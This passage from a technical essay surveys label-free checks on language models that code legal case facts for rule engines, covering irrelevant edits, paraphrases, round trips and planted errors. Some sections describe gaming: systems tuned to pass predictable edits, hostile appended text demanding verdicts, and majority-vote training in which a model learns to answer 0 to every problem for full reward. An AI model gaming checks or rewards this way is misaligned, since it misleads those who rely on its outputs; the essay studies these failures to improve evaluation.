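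Must-change edits require a little labelling, because somebody has to work out the expected change. This is often easier than labelling the case. For example, moving the date by ten days should lower the day count by ten whether the correct count was 200, 178 or 170, so nobody has to first settle the dispute about September.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

The engine's list of inputs can help identify details that should not matter. For example, occupation is not on the supplement's list, so no rule can use it. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal requirement of LexGuard, a system in which language models extract facts from Chinese criminal cases and a solver applies the statutes. The formal rules may not include attributes such as ethnicity or wealth when they are legally irrelevant. Two cases that differ only in those attributes must then get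 the same result if the extracted facts are the same. But the model still reads about the defendant's wealth when it extracts the facts, so the guarantee does not cover errors in extraction.

A detail that is not an input can still be evidence for one. If the edit changed Mara from a nurse to a ship's engineer, a careful reader would wonder how many nights she spent at her father's house. A lower day count, or a refusal to give one, might then be correct, but the check would still flag it. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a defendant's occupation affects sentencing, and dealt with this problem by leaving out crimes such as accepting bribes, where occupation can matter legally.

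Some details look even more like inputs. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates bankruptcy cases from encoded statutes and adds facts that should not affect the answer. In one case, a debtor moves to Wisconsin and then spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course. Her name is also on an $8,150 savings account that belongs to her nephew. The benchmark treats the course, which resembles Mara's September, as irrelevant because such a stay does not change a person's legal home. Deciding that these facts are irrelevant requires some legal knowledge.

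Where the law is unsettled, whether an edit should change the coded value can depend on how the law is read. If someone deletes the words about Mara coming home at weekends, a model that treats the course as a temporary absence should stay at 200 days. One that counts only days at home should drop from 178 to 170, and one that treats the whole month as a break should stay at 170. No outcome proves an error, but the values before and after the edit together show which convention the model follows, and a lawyer can then decide whether it is the right one.

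### Gender, wealth and sympathy

Most legal experiments that change irrelevant details measure the effect on verdicts, sentences or damages. They test whether such details influence a model's judgment, but not how often they cause the model to miscode a fact for a rule engine.

The largest of these experiments is by Hu and colleagues. They built 177,100 versions of case facts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by replacing the text that disclosed one of 65 factors, such as the defendant's gender or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. They then asked 16 models to sentence the defendant. At a temperature of 0, changing a factor changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments on average. They did not subtract a baseline, so this is not an excess flip rate, and they note that models' answers can vary even at this temperature.

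A second analysis avoids this problem by looking for shifts in a consistent direction, since random variation goes both ways. For each of 96 factor values, a regression compared versions of the same judgment. With a significance threshold of 10%, chance alone would produce about ten significant effects per model. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more. Where gender had an effect, women generally got lighter sentences. Where household registration had an effect, rural defendants tended to get heavier sentences. Both patterns match earlier findings about human courts. More accurate models were also more biased, perhaps because real sentences reflect the same biases. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason before answering, so the rates may not hold for current frontier models.

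Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 on short invented cases and averaged ten valid answers per version. In one case, an embezzler was either a doctor or a receptionist. For three of the models, the average sentence differed by about three months or less between the two versions, and not all in the same direction. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. In an employment discrimination case, all five models awarded about 1.6 to 3 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one.

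Ten runs per company are too few when the awards vary this much. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest ratio between average awards against the prestigious company and the ordinary one, and its awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The $325 million award must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary one averaged $24.3 million and totaled only $243 million. Without that award, the average for the prestigious company falls from $74.5 million to about $46.7 million, and the ratio falls from about three to less than two. Prestige may also be relevant here, since employees of a prestigious firm may have lost more pay.

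*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges had responded to sympathy. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had, even when told to consider it. The model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant (Posner and Saran, 2025, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*). In a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, AI models applied the rules without a mistake, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026).

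In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models played jurors with various backgrounds who heard emotional statements from defendants. The jurors' early impressions tended to stick. A statement could help or hurt the defendant, and some decisions followed the juror's ideology or affinity with the defendant.

These results are easier to reconcile if irrelevant details matter most where the law leaves the most room for judgment. A damages award leaves much more room than an appeal with a clear precedent, and in Liu's experiment such details changed the models' answers on damages a great deal, though they barely affected the same models' answers on the doctor's sentence. The same may be true of coded inputs, though none of these experiments tests that directly. Mara's earnings are a sum, so her occupation should seldom affect how a model codes them. But whether she "lived with" her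 father in September is open to argument, and details about how devoted she is could change the model's answer.

### Added sentences

Another kind of irrelevant edit adds text instead of replacing it. In 2023 the GSM-IC test added an irrelevant sentence to primary-school maths problems. In 2024 GSM-NoOp added remarks to maths problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. One remark said that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell in both tests, but the models tested are long out of date.

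In law, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put multiple-choice questions between two blocks of scenic description. Three OpenAI models differed in how well they handled this, and the same change sometimes moved their results in opposite directions. This was deliberately an easy version of the problem, because the scenery was clearly irrelevant to the case. But people who write their own claims add details that might seem relevant.

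OpenExempt adds such details to bankruptcy cases. A person who files for bankruptcy in the United States can protect some property from creditors, up to dollar limits. Where that person lived in the previous 730 days determines which state's rules apply. The benchmark asks models which sets of rules are available, which exemptions fit each asset, how much property remains unprotected, and what the best complete plan is. It derives the correct answers from encoded statutes. The table gives F1 scores without and with the irrelevant facts, each based on 100 cases.

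| Model | Available rules | Exemptions for each asset | Unprotected total | Complete plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.785 → 0.843 | 0.824 → 0.837 | 0.862 → 0.850 | 0.844 → 0.529 |
| o3 | 0.808 → 0.845 | 0.816 → 0.832 | 0.868 → 0.764 | 0.876 → 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.835 → 0.895 | 0.840 → 0.839 | 0.865 → 0.837 | 0.870 → 0.639 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.810 → 0.865 | 0.597 → 0.535 | 0.511 → 0.557 | 0.611 → 0.305 |
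| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.835 → 0.887 | 0.755 → 0.738 | 0.789 → 0.705 | 0.817 → 0.507 |

The first two tasks are the closest to coding, because the model picks from a fixed set of answers based on the narrated facts. Irrelevant facts did little harm on these tasks, except to the weaker models, and all five scores for available rules rose. Servantez and colleagues suggest that extra information may prompt more careful analysis, but all the models worked on the same cases, so a slightly easier set would also have raised every score.

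The complete plans got much worse. Servantez and colleagues attribute this to the longer chain of reasoning. Another possibility is that the models may have counted the nephew's savings account as the debtor's property and then protected it under some exemption. The unprotected total could then still be right, while the plan would include an asset that the debtor does not own. That would fit the results for o3, which still scored 0.764 on the total but fell to 0.148 on the plan. If so, the models made an input error that did not show in the total.

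A separate test added people's opinions to the narratives, such as their views on whether an asset was exempt. These opinions have no legal force. On matching exemptions to assets, GPT-5 did no worse with the opinions (0.858) than without them (0.824), but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.755 to 0.533 and GPT-4.1 from 0.313 to 0.143. An equivalent edit for Mara would add that her sister thinks the bonus doesn't count as earnings. This edit seems useful for testing real claims, since claimants often argue their case while describing it.

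All these scores are averages for groups of cases, so flips in opposite directions cancel out, and the scores do not show how often a given answer flipped.

### Changes that models ignore

The opposite failure is excessive invariance, in which a model's answer stays the same after a change that should have altered it. The term comes from image recognition, where researchers modified pictures until people saw a different object but the classifier's answer did not change. They found that training a classifier to resist small changes could make this failure worse.

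This can happen in many ways in legal coding. GPT-4o tends to dismiss sympathetic facts, which is desirable if they do nothing but evoke sympathy. But suppose Mara adds that her father is frightened at night, and that she sits up with him for two hours every Sunday on top of the daily three. This detail is emotive, but it also brings her weekly hours from 21 to 23. A model that has learned to disregard appeals to sympathy might also disregard the extra hours.

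Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring this in law. They wrote 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, each an original and an edited version, and recorded which statutes applied to each version. An edit might add that the suspect surrendered, or change an amount or a state of mind. On edits that should change the applicable statutes, GPT-5.2 alone scored 0.74 on "change alignment", and LexGuard, which uses the same model with a solver, scored 0.84.

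The paper's main text defines the score as the share of cases in which the answer changed, but its appendix defines it as an average score on the edited cases. The score therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 ignored 26% of the changes. By a stricter measure, GPT-5.2 got the new set of statutes exactly right 69% of the time, and LexGuard did so 77% of the time. Some of the remaining answers may have been wrong before the edit too.

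LexGuard's score for specific offences was 81% when the edit changed what the suspect did, 62.5% when it changed amounts, 59% when it changed consequences, and 51% when it changed the suspect's state of mind or role. The last three figures are based on 13 to 24 cases each, so their order means little. LexGuard extracts facts and links each one to a passage, but these scores measure only the statutes it chose. A wrong statute could come from a missed fact, a badly encoded rule or a faulty match between the two.

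The same paper also tested changes that should not matter by appending hostile text, such as an invented legal authority or a demand for a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 kept the same answer in only 6% of cases and LexGuard in 26%. A claimant could put such text in a narrative, but the test is less relevant to ordinary details because resisting hostile text is a different skill from ignoring a detail such as an occupation.

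### How many errors the check catches

A catch rate can be calculated for general language tasks. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the full results of the 560,000 tests by Terragni's group and compares each violation with the known answer to the original question. One edit added a random sentence to the end of the text. Out of every 100 original answers, about 35 were wrong, and this test flagged about 6 of them. It also flagged about 5 of the 65 correct answers. The catch rate was therefore about 17% and the false-alarm rate about 8%. Among the answers that passed, about 33% were still wrong, only slightly below the 35% for all the original answers.

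The models were from 2023 and 2024, and one of the three tasks allowed several right answers, which exaggerates the error rate. But the main reason for the low catch rate is that a model that gets the original wrong usually gets the edited version wrong in the same way, and this probably applies to codings as well. When tests that had flagged a violation were rerun, only 28% flagged one in all ten runs, so many of the flips were partly due to chance.

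Crude must-change edits performed no better. One test removed keywords and required the answer to change. It flagged roughly half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, about what random flagging would do. The published totals for this edit are not quite consistent, so this estimate is rough. Removing a keyword often leaves the correct answer unchanged, and the test then flags a model that correctly gives the same answer again. Deleting Mara's bonus is a much better edit because its effect on one input is known exactly.

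An irrelevant edit can expose an error only if the error depends on the detail that changed or varies from run to run. Bias depends on such a detail, and so does distraction. For instance, a model might add Mara's father's pension to her earnings whenever the narrative mentions it. To find that error, someone has to edit or remove the pension. The edit won't expose a misreading that is present in both versions. If the model reads "three hours a day" as three hours a week, it will do so for a nurse, a teacher and a cleaner. Changing three hours to four would expose the misreading, because the weekly figure would rise by one instead of seven.

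### Passing by learning the edits

A system can also pass because its developers know which edits to expect. If an agency always swaps names and occupations, a developer can delete both from every narrative before the model reads it, so the swaps have no effect. This is a sensible protection against bias, provided that the occupation is not evidence for anything. But the check can then detect only random errors, and a perfect score would be no reason to trust the earnings figure.

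Must-change edits can become just as predictable. If every test removes the words "plus a bonus of", a model tuned to pass could learn to look for that phrase and still overlook a sentence such as "her employer gave her another 1,500 at Christmas". An agency can make such shortcuts harder to learn by varying the facts it edits and their wording, and by withholding some edits from the developers. It also helps to include edits that look irrelevant but matter, such as changing Mara's occupation from nurse to live-in carer for another family, which should at least raise a question about where she slept.

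## Experiments that reword the narrative or translate the coding back

In a paraphrase check, one model rewords Mara's story without changing its facts, and a program compares the codings of the two versions, as in an irrelevant-edit check. A coder might add the bonus to the salary in "14,200, plus a bonus of 1,500" but overlook it in "her employer paid her 1,500 on top of her salary of 14,200". The two earnings figures would then differ, and a person would look at the case.

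This check works only if the reworded narrative means the same as the original. If the rewriting model drops the bonus, a coder that handles bonuses correctly enters 15,700 for the original and 14,200 for the reworded version, so the check flags a correct coding. A coder that always leaves out bonuses enters 14,200 both times, so the check misses the error.

### Confirming that the meaning stayed the same

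The simplest safeguard is a program that lists every number, date and name in the original and checks that each one appears in the new version. It would detect a missing 1,500, but not the loss of the words "came home at weekends".

A language model can look for such losses by judging entailment in both directions. The rewording has added something if it doesn't follow from the original, and has left something out if the original doesn't follow from it. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) investigates whether checking the meaning of altered texts makes such tests more valid. Since models tend to find entailment where there is none, a person should still read a sample of the rewordings.

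Another option is to restrict which words can change. Kordjamshidi and colleagues wrote a prompt that does this to make near-copies of tax cases for a quiz that tested whether models had memorized the originals. The prompt forbids changes to dates, amounts, section numbers, names, negations and legal terms such as "dependent" and "gross income". It also suggests swaps that are meant to be safe, but they aren't safe under every statute. One replaces "lived" with "resided", which in Mara's case could suggest legal residence, and that might continue during a temporary absence. Another replaces "had no income" with "earned no income", which is also true of someone who lives on interest. Whoever approves a list of synonyms needs to have read the definitions of the engine's inputs.

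### A rewording that moves a contested input

Someone rewording the statement that Mara "spent September on a course and came home at weekends" might innocently write that she "stayed in another city in September". The two versions suggest different day counts, though most readers would see little difference between them.

| Wording | Reading it encourages | Days |
|---|---|---|
| spent September on a course and came home at weekends | a temporary absence | 200 |
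| stayed in another city in September for a course and came home at weekends | only days at home count | 178 |
| stayed in another city in September for a course and visited her father at weekends | the course interrupts residence | 170 |

The second version emphasizes the nights away from home. The third also replaces "came home" with "visited", so her father's house no longer sounds like her home. A strict judge of entailment would reject both versions because the original never mentions another city, but a lenient one might accept them.

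If 200 is the right value and the coder changes it to 178 after the rewording, the flag on the original coding is a false alarm. It is still useful because it shows the reviewer that the value depends on what "lived with" means and that the coder has no fixed way of counting absences. An agency could then add a rule for absences to the description of the input, which should prevent the same false alarm in later cases that involve a course or a hospital stay.

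### Tax cases with new numbers, rules and wording

Kordjamshidi and colleagues built a test set called SARA+ by altering the SARA tax cases, mostly with GPT-5.2. They changed numbers in the statute, in both the English text and the Prolog rules. They also changed numbers in the cases by up to 30% either way, in both the narrative and the hand-written facts, and ran the Prolog program to get the new answers. For yes/no questions about an amount of tax, they created false statements by shifting the correct figure by about 1% to 5%. They paraphrased another 172 yes/no cases that needed no arithmetic without changing the meaning or numbers, so the old answers still applied. People checked all the new rules but only some of the new cases.

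Twelve models then answered the cases directly and also coded them as Prolog facts, which a solver combined with the hand-coded rules. The table shows the models' average accuracy, calculated from their published scores.

| What changed | Yes/no with arithmetic, direct | Yes/no with arithmetic, coded | Tax owed, direct | Tax owed, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.2% | 94.1% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
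| Numbers in the cases | 83.3% | 94.6% | 52.9% | 79.2% |
| Numbers in the rules | 83.4% | 93.5% | 56.1% | 79.5% |
| Both | 78.1% | 92.2% | 49.6% | 79.8% |

Coding lost much less accuracy than direct answering, though not for every model. o4-mini's coding accuracy on tax owed fell from 85% to 68% when the numbers in the cases changed.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute part of the drop in the accuracy of direct answers to memorization. A model that repeats a remembered answer will get the case wrong once the correct answer changes. In their memorization quiz, a model had to pick a case's exact original wording from among near-copies. After a correction for guessing, even the lowest estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 90.5%, compared with 24.5% for GPT-4o.

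Some of the drop may have another cause. With new numbers in the cases, nine of the 12 models scored between 83% and 86% on the yes/no questions, a narrow range for such different models. They may all have struggled with the same close false statements, or some of the English text may not quite have matched the Prolog version. The answer key came from the same Prolog rules that the coding method used, so a mismatch would have lowered only the scores for direct answers.

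New wording made very little difference with either method:

| Model | Direct, original → reworded | Coded, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% → 90% | 81% → 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92% → 89% | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 92% | 80% → 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% → 90% | 79% → 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% → 89% | 80% → 80% |
| Average of all 12 | 88.8% → 88.2% | 78.6% → 78.8% |

GPT-5.2, which had written the paraphrases, showed the largest change, a gain of six points on direct answers. A model may answer more accurately when the text is in its own phrasing. But GPT-5.2's coding accuracy did not improve, so the gain may be due to chance. Either way, it seems wiser to use a different model for the rewording.

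### What a steady average hides

The accuracy figures for reworded cases are averages, but a paraphrase check depends on how the result changes in each case. With 172 cases and 80% accuracy, about 138 results are right and 34 are wrong. If rewording changes none of them, accuracy stays at 80% and a check that compares results catches no errors. If rewording makes all 34 wrong results right and 34 of the right ones wrong, accuracy also stays at 80%, but the check catches every error and wrongly flags about 25% of the right results. The published scores are consistent with both of these outcomes and with any between them.

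They also don't show that the coded values were right. The hand-written facts had produced the correct answer in every SARA case, so the 20% or so of wrong results must come from the facts that the models wrote. The share of wrong codings is probably higher, because a wrong coding can still produce the right yes-or-no answer. If wrong codings did so half the time, an accuracy of 79% would mean that 42% of the codings were wrong.

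The steady score of the direct answers may also be partly due to memory rather than an ability to read different phrasings. The paraphrased cases kept the numbers and answers of the originals, so a model that had memorized a case might still recognize it.

### Larger tests of rewording

Cho and colleagues ran 560,000 tests of language models using 36 relations, one of which was paraphrasing. About 31 of every 100 original answers were wrong. The paraphrase test flagged about 7 of those, along with about 10 of the 69 correct answers. These figures give a catch rate of about 23% and a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Of the answers that passed, 29% were still wrong. Paraphrasing caught more errors than adding a random sentence did, but it also raised more false alarms, so it was no better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

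In one of their tasks, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither, which resembles coding an input with three permitted values. Across all the relations they tried on this task, the tests flagged about 21% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. In one example, GPT-4 first answered correctly that a text about a man playing music did not settle whether he was performing. After a paraphrase, it wrongly answered that he was, so the error the test found was in the second answer.

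The overall failure rate of 18% is an average over very different tests. Some almost never failed, and one failed 80% of the time. That test swapped two people or things in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, and required the model to name the opposite relation. Several answers can be correct ("son" and "successor" both describe Charles II's relation to Charles I), so many of the failures were probably not errors. Codings should have this problem less often, since a program can compare dates and amounts exactly.

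Altered meaning is harder to avoid and was the most common cause of false alarms. In *LLMORPH*, a description of their testing tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report that between 0% and 70% of violations were false alarms, depending on the relation and task. An older open model did the paraphrasing, and a current one would presumably keep the meaning more often.

Repeating a test does not remove these false alarms. When Cho and colleagues reran failed tests, 46% of the false alarms caused by altered text recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. This makes sense because a reliable model will respond to a real change of meaning every time. When a flag keeps recurring, it may therefore be worth checking the rewording first.

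*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a newer legal experiment, gave human-rights cases to small open models and reworded the question while keeping the facts and the legal authority unchanged. Between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model, but each model had only about 30 cases, or roughly four to seven flips. Some flips were probably ordinary variation, which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also found when the questions were identical. The experiment also measured verdicts, while a rule engine needs facts. Still, it is a reminder that rewording the description of an input could change a coding as easily as rewording the narrative could.

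Terragni suggests a more modest use of the tests, running the same set whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching the failure rate. A sudden rise would be worth investigating even if many of the failures were false alarms.

### Translating the coding back

A round-trip check starts from the coding instead of the narrative. Suppose a model has made two mistakes with Mara, entering three hours of care a week and earnings of 14,200. The check would go like this:

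1. The model codes the narrative as 200 days, 3 hours and 14,200.
2. A second model, which sees only the coding, writes: "In 2025 Mara lived with a relative for 200 days, gave three hours of care a week, and earned 14,200 including bonuses."
3. The coder codes that sentence and gets 200, 3 and 14,200.
4. A program compares the two codings, finds no difference and accepts the first one.

The check misses both mistakes because it doesn't use the narrative after the first step. It catches an error in the first coding only if a later step fails to reproduce it. For example, the first Prolog facts might wrongly show Mara paying a salary to the hospital where she works. If the second model writes the more plausible sentence, that the hospital paid Mara, the next coding will differ from the first and expose the error. The check would miss the error if the model translated the facts more faithfully,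 because the next coding would then match the first.

A variant skips the second coding and compares the new prose with the original narrative. If one has "three hours of care a week" and the other has "three hours of care a day", a judge has a good chance of noticing. The judge can also see the bonus, because it has the whole narrative rather than only a cited passage.

### Rules from two Texas codes

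Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested the full round trip on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated the rules into logical formulas, turned the formulas back into prose, and translated the prose into formulas again. A solver then checked whether the first and second formulas were logically equivalent. The study tested this check on the legal rules that a rule engine applies, not on the facts of a case.

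Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the code. To test whether the check was informative, Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, much smaller language model compare each original rule with the prose version of its formula. They counted a rule as drifted if the two texts seemed unrelated or contradictory. Across the four combinations of model and code, rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.3 times as often as rules that passed.

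The check looks weaker in the pooled counts. Of 453 translations, 86 had drifted, and the check flagged 47 of those (55%). It also flagged 148 of the 367 that hadn't drifted (40%). About 15% of the translations that passed had drifted, compared with 19% of all translations. These rates are rough because the small model is an unreliable judge of legal text.

One of the researchers read 25 rules with their formulas, without seeing which had passed the check, and found faults more often in those that failed (3 of 11) than in those that passed (1 of 14). All four faults were minor. With so few rules, a split at least this favourable to the check would occur by chance about one time in five.

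Many of the false alarms probably came from the later steps. When a rule failed, a model read all the texts and formulas and named the first step that had gone wrong. Claude traced the failure to the original formula in only 25% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife rules, and most often to the final translation. GPT-5.2 traced it to the original formula in 83% and 97%, but mostly because of an instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, its rate on the first round of traffic diagnoses fell from 84% to 9%. An agency could not rely on either model's diagnoses to determine whether the original coding was wrong.

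Amrollahi and colleagues also had the models repair the step they had identified as faulty and try again, up to three times. The number of accepted translations rose from 258 to 378, which saved a lot of review, but they were no more reliable, since the share that had drifted stayed at 15.1%. After repair, translations that still failed had drifted about 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as those that passed.

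The check would probably flag far fewer codings than rules. A traffic rule can have nested conditions and exceptions, which are easy to garble in translation. Mara's coding is three numbers, which almost any competent model can put into a sentence and recover.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports a similar problem with safety requirements for a dialysis machine. All 64 requirements passed a round trip. Yet when the model translated each requirement five times from the original text, 12 of the 64 produced formulas that were not equivalent. In one example, the formulas disagreed on whether a permitted temperature range included its end points, 33°C and 40°C. The comparison isn't strict, because the system is designed to clarify ambiguous requirements before it builds the model used in the round trip. But we would expect this result,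 because once a formula excludes 33°C, the prose written from it will read "above 33°C", and the next formula will exclude it too. In the same way, a coding of 170 days becomes a sentence about 170 days that leaves out the question about September.

### Measuring a check with planted errors

Natural errors are hard to collect because someone has to find them first. Researchers can instead take correct codings, add known errors to some of them, and measure how often a check catches those errors and how often it wrongly flags the unchanged codings. In Mara's coding, they might change 15,700 to 14,200 or 21 hours to 3. The method requires correct codings to start from, but each one can supply many test cases.

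*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested back-translation on mathematics. Its benchmark, DriftBench, pairs more than 2,100 English statements with versions in the formal language Lean, and uses fixed rules to plant errors such as a dropped condition or a swapped "for all" and "there exists". With each check set to a false-alarm rate of about 3%, translating the formal version back into English and comparing it with the original caught 58.9% of the errors. A language model that judged the two versions directly caught 63.3%.

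The paper's own method, which caught 89.6%, derives consequences from the English statement and uses a proof program to test whether the formal version has the same ones. For example, Mara's narrative implies that she earned more than 15,000, which a coding of 14,200 contradicts. If one coding in ten were wrong and these rates carried over, the residual error would be about 4.5% with back-translation, 4.0% with the direct judge and 1.2% with the method based on consequences.

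If every damaged item in a test of this kind looks edited and every correct one looks untouched, a judge can score well by spotting edits rather than errors. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, therefore added rewrites that change the form of a correct item but not its meaning, such as a double negation. These make up about a third of their 3,234 items, which pair English requirements with formal versions in four languages. A test of codings could do the same by reordering the facts or writing 15700.00 for 15,700.

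Their tool, also called Claimcheck, uses the variant of the round trip that compares prose with prose. One model describes the formal version in English without access to the requirement, and another compares that description with the requirement. The table compares this method with a single model call that is given the requirement, the formal version and the same hints about harmless rewrites. The rates are derived from the published scores for two of the languages.

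| Language | Single call: catch rate / false-alarm rate | Claimcheck: catch rate / false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 92% / 14% | 95% / 8% |
| Lean | 96% / 30% | 88% / 13% |

On Lean, the tool missed more errors but raised less than half as many false alarms. When Amster and colleagues gave the describing model the requirement, the catch rate fell by 6 to 9 points across the four languages, presumably because the requirement influenced the model's description. For the same reason, a model that describes Mara's coding should not receive her narrative. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge Amster and colleagues tried, a version of the tool did about as well as the single call with hints, so the extra step may matter less as models improve.

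### Why planted errors can be too easy

In two of the four languages in claimcheck, 92% and 83% of the planted errors reversed the whole statement, which Amster and colleagues describe as the easiest defect in the benchmark to catch. They also cite a 2025 test by Yu and colleagues on errors that models had made naturally, in which the round trip had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for a direct judge. DriftBench has a separate set of 384 natural outputs, but Mohammad and Sheikh report only how well the verdicts on it agreed with experts, not the share of errors caught.

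Planted errors also differ from natural ones in that the model doing the checking has no particular tendency to repeat them, which matters more for codings. In the tax experiment by Jurayj and colleagues, a single coding run gave the right tax in 83% of cases across the first four models. If someone had planted wrong figures at random among correct results, a second run would have caught at least about 83% of them, since a right answer never matches a wrong one. The second run caught 20 of the models' own 48 errors, or 42%.

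A more realistic way to plant an omission is to change the narrative and leave the coding alone. A tester could start with a version of Mara's story that has no bonus and is correctly coded as 14,200, then add a sentence about the bonus on page four. The coding would now contain the error a careless reader would make. That error may also be harder to catch. On Dafny, a single call without hints missed a quarter of the errors researchers had planted in the English requirement. Agencies could also keep the wrong codings that reviewers find as test cases, although these would not include errors that nobody noticed.

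### Close rewordings and copied mistakes

A paraphrase check is most likely to miss a wrong coding when the new wording is close to the old. If the paraphrase only replaces "lived" with "resided" and "in" with "during", the check is effectively a second run on the same text. Larger changes test the coder more. Moving the bonus to another paragraph, or describing it without the word "bonus", might expose a coder that looks for that word. But the more the text changes, the more likely it is that the meaning has changed too.

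The design of the coding system can have the same effect as a rewording that changes too little. Suppose the system first condenses every narrative into a standard summary and then codes the summary. If the summary always leaves out payments other than salary, every rewording of Mara's story is reduced to the same few lines, and her coding looks very stable because her earnings come out as 14,200 each time.

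In the round trip, a judge comparing the prose with the narrative can miss a mistake because of how the prose is worded. If the second model writes only "Mara earned 14,200", the judge will find almost the same words on the first page of her narrative and accept them. If it writes "Mara's total earnings, with all bonuses included, were 14,200", the sentence conflicts with the bonus on page four. The prose should therefore state each input's full definition along with its value, so that the judge knows what else to look for.

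## Training experiments that use a check as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to produce whatever gets the highest reward, even if its designers wanted something else.

Because a label-free check needs no answer key, an agency could use one as a training reward, for example by having a model code thousands of old narratives and rewarding it whenever two codings of the same narrative match. However, an agreement check works on a fixed model only because wrong codings match less often than right ones. In the earlier example with 10% of codings wrong, a wrong coding recurred with probability *q* = 0.6 and a right one with probability *r* = 0.95, so checking reduced the error rate to 6.6%. Rewarding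 matches pushes both probabilities towards 1. If both reach 1 and the model is no more accurate, agreement rises from 91.5% to 100% and the error rate after checking returns to 10%.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, observed something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. One run rewarded correct answers and another the most common answer among the model's own samples. The share of samples giving the most common answer rose much faster in the second run. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at about the same time, around step 125. In their main results, rewarding the most common answer raised accuracy on these problems from 7.5% to 22%, compared with 63% for training on correct answers. The 63% is partly due to the model learning the answers to the problems it was tested on.

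### Rewarding the most common answer

The second run uses majority-vote reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes an early version. The model answers a question several times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. After an update, the new model generates the answers for the next vote. This should help as long as the most common answer is correct more often than a single answer.

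The correct answer plays no part in the reward. Let *p* be the probability of the most common answer. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model. If the most common answer always wins the vote, the best the model can do against that penalty is to multiply the odds of that answer by a constant:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If each new model becomes the reference for the next round, the odds of the leading value keep growing and *p* approaches 1. For example, if a model leaves out Mara's bonus in 60% of runs and each round doubles the odds of the leading value, later models will eventually leave out the bonus in almost every run.

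| Rounds of training | Enters 14,200 (wrong) | Enters 15,700 (right) | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 76% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 86% |

Accuracy falls from 40% to 8% while agreement rises from 52% to 86%. If the model had started with the right value in 60% of runs, the same training would have raised its accuracy to 92%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that a wide family of rewards based on the model's own outputs, including rewards for confidence, strengthen the model's initial preferences. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. The exception was training on small sets of questions, which avoided collapse even when all the model's initial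 preferences were wrong.

Larger votes don't help with a fixed model, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that they don't help in training either. In the example, 15,700 would win a vote of 16 runs by luck about 21% of the time. It would win a larger vote less often, so the model would learn the omission more reliably.

### A model that answered 0 to everything

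*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on science questions, rewarding it for answers that matched the majority of 16 it gave to the same question. Its performance improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 the model was answering 0 to every problem and earning the full reward, because all its answers agreed.

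The reasoning before the final answer was still sensible in the two printed examples. In a problem about a sucrose solution, the model worked out the right answer, 68.4 g, and then gave 0 as its final answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every maths problem.

A model has difficulty recovering from this state because the training methods in these experiments compare each answer's reward with the average for the group of answers to the same question. When every answer earns 1, none is above average, so the votes provide no signal for changing the model.

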